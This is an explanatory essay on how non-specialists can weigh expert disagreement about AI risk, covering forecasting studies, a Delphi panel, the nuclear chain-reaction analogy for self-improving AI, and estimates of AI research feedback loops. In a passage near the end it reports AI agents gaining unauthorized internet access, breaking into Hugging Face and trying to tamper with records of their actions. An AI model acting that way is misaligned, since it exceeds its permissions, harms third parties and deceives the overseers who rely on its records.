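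| Kind of premise | Share of premises, existential risk | Share of root disagreements, existential risk | Share of root disagreements, jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Guests mentioned facts most often but seldom disagreed about them. In a third debate, about AI companions, values and definitions seemed to matter more, because guests disagreed about whether a bond with a machine can be a genuine relationship. That debate had too few arguments to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

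Experts may agree on the facts and still disagree about AI risk. Yann LeCun, Hinton's opponent in the dispute over extinction, compares AI with jet engines, which engineers made safe through decades of small improvements. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, and compares permanently safe AI with a perpetual motion machine. LeCun can accept the physics of perpetual motion, and Yampolskiy can accept the history of jet engines, without either changing his mind. Each rejects the other's comparison as a guide to AI because they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for engineers to correct each fault, and whether anyone could recover from the worst faults.

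The method has several weaknesses. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the guest had not stated and the models had to infer. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked them against summaries written by language models, not against the interviews. They also did not check the later step of finding and labelling disagreements. For existential risk, the two models working independently had both found only 74 per cent of the conflicts on the final list.

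Some of the labels are debatable too. One question was whether past success with countermeasures is a guide to a risk that allows no second chance. The models classed it as "factual", but it could equally be a question about causes. Podcast guests are also not a representative sample of experts. The results describe one public debate reasonably well, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern.

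### How little argument changed minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists in various risks made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, but the gap remained wide after months of discussion.

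Rosenberg and Karger (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, describe a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for cruxes, in this case questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates.

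Neither group moved far towards the other. By their own estimates, resolving one of the best cruxes they found would narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one. The next few years are therefore unlikely to settle the dispute. Part of the disagreement is about when the danger will come, since the two groups were much closer about the distant future. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over that period at 30 per cent and the concerned group put it at 40, though this question also covered outcomes short of extinction.

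### How the forecasts have scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
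| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the domain experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Specialists may simply expect fast progress in their own field, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

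Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

The correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk was close to zero. The accuracy scores therefore give an outsider some reason to prefer the domain experts on how fast AI will advance, but not on whether it will cause extinction. Someone who underestimates the speed of AI progress may still be right that people will be able to control the result.

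### A panel of risk specialists

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study run in three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. On average, the specialists gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies added no further safeguards.

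Different definitions of catastrophe could explain much of the gap between the Delphi panel's far higher figure and the estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier studies, which ran from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for 2030. The earlier studies required about 800 million deaths. The Delphi panel could count one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is less than the damage Hurricane Katrina did in 2005.

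The choice of experts may explain some of the rest. The panelists worked on AI risk, some had volunteered, and they estimated the severity only of risks in their own areas. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts.

The panel's averages also hide disagreement. If four people put a risk at 2 per cent and one puts it at 92, the average is 20 per cent, although nobody gave a figure near that. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. When each expert chose three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 per cent of the lists.

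The panel agreed more about who was most exposed to harm and who should prevent it. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle most of the remaining disagreement about exposure, but that disagreement about responsibility is largely a matter of values. For example, no measurement can determine how much blame a company deserves for renting computers to a careless AI developer.

### When to average, choose or plan for both

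Averaging works best when experts estimate the same quantity, their errors are partly independent, and guessing too high does about as much harm as guessing too low. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. A finance ministry that needs a growth figure for its next budget can sensibly use the median of many economists' forecasts.

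An average is harder to interpret when experts fall into two distant camps. The ordinary average of 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent, which is a reasonable estimate for someone who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean, another common kind of average, is about 1.5 per cent. Neither figure is a consensus, and anyone who quotes one should say which kind of average it is.

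Picking a side makes more sense than averaging when someone has found a definite error. Averaging Fisher's and Wright's figures for the loss of variation would have given 3/(8n), which had to be wrong if either of them was right. Once Fisher had accepted the correction, an outsider could use Wright's figure. Where no such correction exists, Goldman's five sources of evidence may still favour one expert. If the disagreement is about values, people can choose according to their own.

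When a decision cannot wait for experts to agree, it is often better to plan for more than one outcome. AI Frontiers recommends that governments track wages by occupation, the spread of AI into regulated industries and research productivity, and adapt as evidence comes in. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, covers scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme economic change up to 2030.

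A government can plan for several outcomes without paying for every precaution. Suppose a retraining scheme costs $1 billion to prepare and would save $20 billion if AI progress were rapid, but nothing otherwise. The scheme is worth preparing if the chance of rapid progress is above 5 per cent. At least three quarters of the economists in the survey put the chance higher than that, so a government could go ahead without deciding which of them was right. If the scheme cost $3 billion, the threshold would be 15 per cent, which is in the middle of the economists' range. Their disagreement would then affect the decision, and the government would have good reason to look into who was right.

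## Checks a non-specialist can carry out

Readers can test much of an argument that borrows from another science without learning that science. The checks below start with the easiest, so readers can stop once the argument has clearly failed or no longer seems worth the effort.

1. Restate the argument without the borrowed words. If a word such as "entropy" was standing in for a reason, the gap will show.
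2. Find the source result and its conditions. Textbooks and encyclopedias usually list them, and the result gives no support where they fail.
3. Ask what each borrowed quantity measures in AI. If nobody can say, nobody can check the claim.
4. Trace any number to its origin. People have repeated the odds behind the Compton constant for decades without finding a calculation.
5. See whether the same premises support the opposite conclusion. If they do, the writer must be relying on some further assumption.
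6. Ask one person from each field. This costs time and favours, but specialists know which conditions fail in practice.
7. Ask what evidence remains without the borrowing. Many writers have other reasons for their conclusion.
8. Lower confidence by the support lost, and no further. A bad argument for danger is not evidence of safety, and a bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger.

Thomas and Buckmaster (2013), in *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for Australian parliamentarians, are less hopeful about judging arguments directly. They think people without technical knowledge can only use everyday social judgment to decide whom to believe, and they recommend questions much like Goldman's. They are right about long calculations, but a borrowed argument often has a simpler weak point. For example, a reader who can't solve Lorenz's equations can still ask why a business meeting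 should behave like a heated fluid.

### Fermi's pile

Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison of self-improving AI with a nuclear chain reaction is useful to practise on because part of it holds. He made it in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and returned to it in 2013.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of further splits each split causes. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, and Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 at about the 57th layer. The team held the reaction back with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. As they slowly pulled out the last rod on 2 December, the radiation rose and levelled off several times. Then k reached 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until Fermi stopped the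 reaction 28 minutes later.

Someone who expected the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, to behave much the same with 57 layers as with 56 would have been badly wrong, because the 57th layer made a self-sustaining chain reaction possible. Yudkowsky suggests that AI research could pass a similar threshold once AI systems start to improve AI systems.

Without the nuclear vocabulary, the argument is that improvements to AI help people or machines make further improvements. If each improvement leads on average to more than one other of the same size, progress will sustain itself. The argument still makes sense in these terms, so it passes the first check. The rewording removes only the suggestion of a bomb, which was misleading because Fermi's pile never exploded.

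### The arithmetic and its conditions

Suppose an improvement leads to k further improvements, each of those leads to k more, and so on. Counting the first gain as 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

which adds up to 1/(1 − k) if k is less than 1. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

| k | Total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1.0006 | No limit |
| 1.2 at first, falling by 0.1 each round | 8.4 |

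This is arithmetic, so it applies to software as well as to neutrons, provided that people can count all the gains in the same unit and k stays constant. In the last row, k changes. It starts well above 1, but the total is smaller than for a constant k of 0.9.

In the pile, k stayed nearly constant because one split uranium atom is much like another. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that software is different, since nobody can repeatedly apply the same improvement to the same line of code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why k might fall. If a program already runs at half of its maximum possible efficiency, further improvements can at most double its speed. AI might therefore speed up its own progress for a while and then stall. But k could also rise as AI takes over more of the research.

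### How long each round takes

The comparison also leaves out time. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) explains that about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came out late, as the fragments of split atoms decayed. Without them k would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as these late neutrons appeared. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

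At a k of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. If each round of improvement took three months, as some training runs for new AI models do, the rate of progress would take 289 years to double, compared with three months at a k of 2. Someone who hears only that k is above 1 therefore can't tell whether to expect a crisis.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the "generation time". Some models of AI progress predict that capabilities will reach infinity by a certain date. Nobody expects this literally, but Ord shows that even in the models it requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar result for a model with a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it. This is only mildly reassuring, because with a three-month delay and their illustrative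 values, capability stays finite but the number of times it has doubled still doubles about every six months.

### The remaining checks on the comparison

Physicists can count neutrons, but improvements to AI have no agreed unit. The figures companies publish mostly measure something else. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for each day worked by its research staff. Li and colleagues point out that this does not measure how much the agents' work speeds up research. Agents that spent all day on useless experiments would produce the same figure.

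The number 1.0006 is easy to trace. It describes one pile of bricks in 1942 and has no bearing on AI. Yudkowsky never claimed it did, and he wrote that we should not expect to predict AI progress as precisely as Fermi predicted the pile. A writer who repeated the number without that warning would make the argument look more exact than it is, much as the five-figure threshold did for the positivity ratio.

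The same premises support opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle" with k below 1, a gradual "combustion" with k slightly above 1, and an "explosion" with k far above 1. The formula fits all three, so anyone who predicts one of them needs evidence about k. So does anyone who makes the reassuring argument from economics that AI research will fizzle because research has become steadily less productive in fields from farming to computer chips. AI research may have a different k from those fields.

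A nuclear engineer could explain that delayed neutrons made the pile slow enough to control. An AI researcher could say how long it takes to train and test a new model, and whether bigger models need bigger experiments. An adviser who knows both fields might see at once that these answer the same question. The comparison is too comforting in one respect, which Yudkowsky mentions. Uranium bricks do not push the control rod back out, whereas an AI system might work around an obstacle.

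Little of Yudkowsky's case depends on the comparison with a nuclear pile. He added a footnote to the 2013 paper saying "No argument by analogy is intended", and he relies more on other evidence, such as human evolution. He uses the comparison to explain why k matters, but researchers have to study AI to find k's value.

### What measurements in 2026 show

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to measuring it. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more researchers or computing power. In their model this happens if

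(return to research) × (research gained from better AI) × (AI gained from better algorithms) > 1

They measure AI ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On this scale, they put the last factor at about 6.5. They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort put into research have both roughly tripled each year. The middle factor must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

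They admit they have "almost no evidence" for the middle factor, but make a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model the company released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of 9 per cent per point, about 60 per cent of the 15 per cent their model requires. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made the engineers nine times as productive.

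A reader who traces the inputs can see how uncertain this is. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they believe the figure has been rising. The return to research matters just as much. They assume algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. Using the higher estimate in their formula, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7, which AI would already have passed.

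Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, look further ahead, to a time when AI does all the research. Progress then depends on r, which measures whether the growing number of AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. The paper takes its estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which used historical data from computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. At their average, each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it does now.

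| What researchers estimated | State of AI research | Estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the whole feedback loop | Partly automated, as in 2026 | About 0.6 | Not given |
| r, in three subfields | Fully automated | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.7–2.1, 0.4–2.7 and 1.1–3.2 |

In both rows, a value above 1 means that progress accelerates by itself. The rows describe different stages of automation, so they do not contradict each other. Two of the three ranges for r include values below 1. The estimates use the number of people publishing papers as a rough measure of research effort, and they come from years in which computing power grew quickly. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better ideas may have come from more computing, which would make r too high. Chan and colleagues also explain why r could be too low, for instance because most estimates ignore improvements that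 companies make to a model after its main training.

A shortage of computing power might hold research back even if AI did all the thinking. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data from four AI companies. In one, extra researchers can make up for the shortage. In the other, which assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, they can't. Using more favourable assumptions, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy that fully automates software research and 5 per cent of research elsewhere, and growth became explosive within six years.

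These studies overlap more than their titles suggest. Parker Whitfill worked on three of them. Chan and colleagues cite Cunningham's team for their claim that AI has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it, so a reader who treated the two papers as separate confirmation would count the same rough calculation twice.

The last step is to adjust confidence. Suppose a reader gave runaway AI progress a 10 per cent chance, then raised this to 25 per cent after hearing about Fermi's pile. That tripled the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. After checking, the reader decides that the arithmetic alone, with no value for k, justifies raising the original odds by only half. The odds should then be 1.5:9, or about 14 per cent. The measurements are separate evidence and may move the estimate up or down.

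### Trials of lateral reading

Some steps in the procedure resemble lateral reading, in which people judge an unfamiliar website by leaving it to see what others say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, of Stanford University, described the method after watching ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 students evaluate websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page and trusted its logo or web address. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs and reached better conclusions in much less time.

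Ordinary people can learn to check sources. In a study published in 2022, Wineburg and colleagues tested 499 high school students in one American school district. Students who had six 50-minute lessons on checking online sources improved more at judging websites than students in similar classes without the lessons. The researchers matched the classes rather than assigning them at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gain.

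Searching online to check a false news story can also make people more likely to believe it, by 19 per cent in one experiment that Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in *Nature*. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches led to unreliable sites. People who search for a false story's own phrases tend to find other pages that repeat it.

Lateral reading works best for tracing a number or finding published criticism. It is less useful for judging whether a result from one field applies in another, because it mainly tests whether a source is reputable. In 2006 it would have shown that Barbara Fredrickson was a respected psychologist writing in a leading journal, so the positivity ratio would have passed this check.

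### Judges as gatekeepers

American judges, who usually have no scientific training, have to decide whether experts' reasoning is good enough for a jury to hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court made trial judges "gatekeepers" (Schwartz and Silverman, 2006, *The Draining of Daubert*). The Court suggested asking whether anyone can test a theory and has done so, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field accept it.

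In Daubert v. Merrell Dow, the US Supreme Court also required evidence to fit the question, using the phases of the moon as an example. Astronomy can show whether a certain night was dark, if that matters to the case, but without further evidence it can't show that a full moon made someone more likely to behave irrationally. The astronomy is equally sound in both cases, but the second use depends on an unsupported transfer claim, that a full moon affects behavior.

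*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) shows how a judge can apply this. Robert Joiner, an electrician, blamed his lung cancer on exposure to chemicals called PCBs at work. Some of his experts cited studies in which infant mice developed tumours after injections of massive doses. Joiner was an adult with much lower exposure and a different type of cancer. The trial judge excluded the experts' opinions, and the Supreme Court upheld this because there was "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion".

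The judge did not have to repeat the experiments on mice to ask why they applied to Joiner. Excluding the opinions meant only that these experts had not connected their evidence to Joiner's illness, not that PCBs were harmless.

Judges find some of the other criteria much harder. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state judges, 71 per cent of those approached. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5 per cent clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that some possible observation must be able to prove a theory wrong, and only 4 per cent error rates. The survey tested whether judges could explain the terms, and some may be able to apply ideas they can't define. Still, *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) notes earlier research in which judges used the error rate less often than the other criteria.

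Koehler (2019) calls the Court's guidance "sensible, but vague", since a judge still has to decide when an error rate is low enough, and recommends asking the wider scientific community for help. But a non-specialist can still learn a lot by asking what a method's error rate is. *Up to the Courts* quotes a judge who asked a forensic expert this question. The expert said the rate was zero, because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. A non-specialist can see that this answer is worthless, since the juries may have convicted people because they believed him.

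Training may help. In a survey summarised by CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, judges with more training reported excluding more evidence. They may have become better at spotting weak science, or just stricter. Judges underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, though much less than laypeople did. A simpler task is to recognise an expert who has strayed into another field. The philosopher Mark Satta argues in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) that judges and jurors can often do this by looking at the person's credentials and track record.

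In court, each side pays a lawyer to look for gaps in the other's evidence. Someone reading an article about AI, whether alarming or reassuring, has to look for the gaps on both sides without that help.

### How quick rules misfire

Most people decide whether an argument is worth their time before they check it. In 2019 the AI researcher David Krueger listed quick rules that lead people to dismiss the idea that AI could take over. He thought the rules were generally accurate, and wanted to explain why many machine learning researchers had never looked at the arguments. The table lists the main rules and how well each applies in late 2026.

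| Reason to dismiss the risk | In late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only outsiders worry about it | No longer true |
| Current AI does nothing like it | Much weaker |
| It is too far off to work on now | Much weaker |
| Nobody can test it | Weaker, since researchers can test parts of it |
| Nobody has explained how it would happen | Weaker, though the accounts are disputed |
| People who predict technological doom are usually wrong | Still applies |
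| It sounds like science fiction | Still applies |
| It is too extreme | Still applies |

The rule about outsiders was doubtful even in 2019, since Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, had already voiced concern. By 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had co-written a paper with Chan and colleagues. They expect AI research to become much more automated within a few years, which makes it hard to call the subject too distant to study.

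It also describes an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents separate tests of their hacking skills. The agents set up a message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This is far from a takeover and does not show that one is likely, but people can no longer dismiss the risk on the grounds that no AI system has ever behaved like that.

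Rules that still apply have some value. In 1960 three researchers fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures and found that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite. They cite the prediction because models of runaway AI progress use the same kind of curve. A reader who followed the rule of doubting doomsayers in 1960 would have been right to reject the prediction, but would not have learned why the curve would stop fitting.

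Hopeful predictions fail these rules too. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A forecast in 2019 that AI would solve it within seven years would have sounded extreme and remote from anything AI could then do.

Suppose ten of every 1,000 alarming claims are true, and one of these rules rejects 90 per cent of the false claims and 60 per cent of the true ones. It will reject 897 claims, of which six are true. A busy person can reasonably use this rule to decide what to read, because a rejected claim has less than a one in 100 chance of being true. But one of those six claims could concern a catastrophe, so society needs somebody to read the rejected claims. The rule is also a poor guide once many specialists have studied a claim and still disagree, because much better evidence is available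 by then.

### Ten minutes or a committee

A non-specialist with ten minutes should restate the argument, look up the conditions under which the source result holds, trace the most striking number to its origin and try to reach the opposite conclusion. If the argument compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction, these checks are enough to show that the reaction's growth depends on k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, and that the history of the reactor pile gives no equivalent value for AI. The reader can then leave their confidence roughly where it was. If the argument still looks strong, they can spend another ten minutes looking for a published reply by someone who works in AI.

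A legislative committee should do all eight steps, because it can call witnesses from both fields and in some countries compel companies to provide information. It should ask reassuring witnesses the same questions as alarming ones. For example, if an economist testifies that ideas always become harder to find, the committee should ask for the evidence from AI research.

A non-specialist can also ask for the missing measurements. Chan and colleagues recommend requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, computing for experiments and computing for running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that last category, although OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap survey asking managers at AI companies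 how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be opinions, but they would help show whether a shortage of computing could stop AI from speeding up its own development.

The committee should request this information early. Li and colleagues used Chan's central estimates to calculate how soon an ideal observer could tell accelerating progress from steady growth. If progress came in steps of 1 per cent, the observer would need about seven months, leaving about ten before the model's runaway point. If each step doubled the quality of the software, the observer would need 17 months, leaving less than two. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but real observers would probably take longer because they see only what companies publish.
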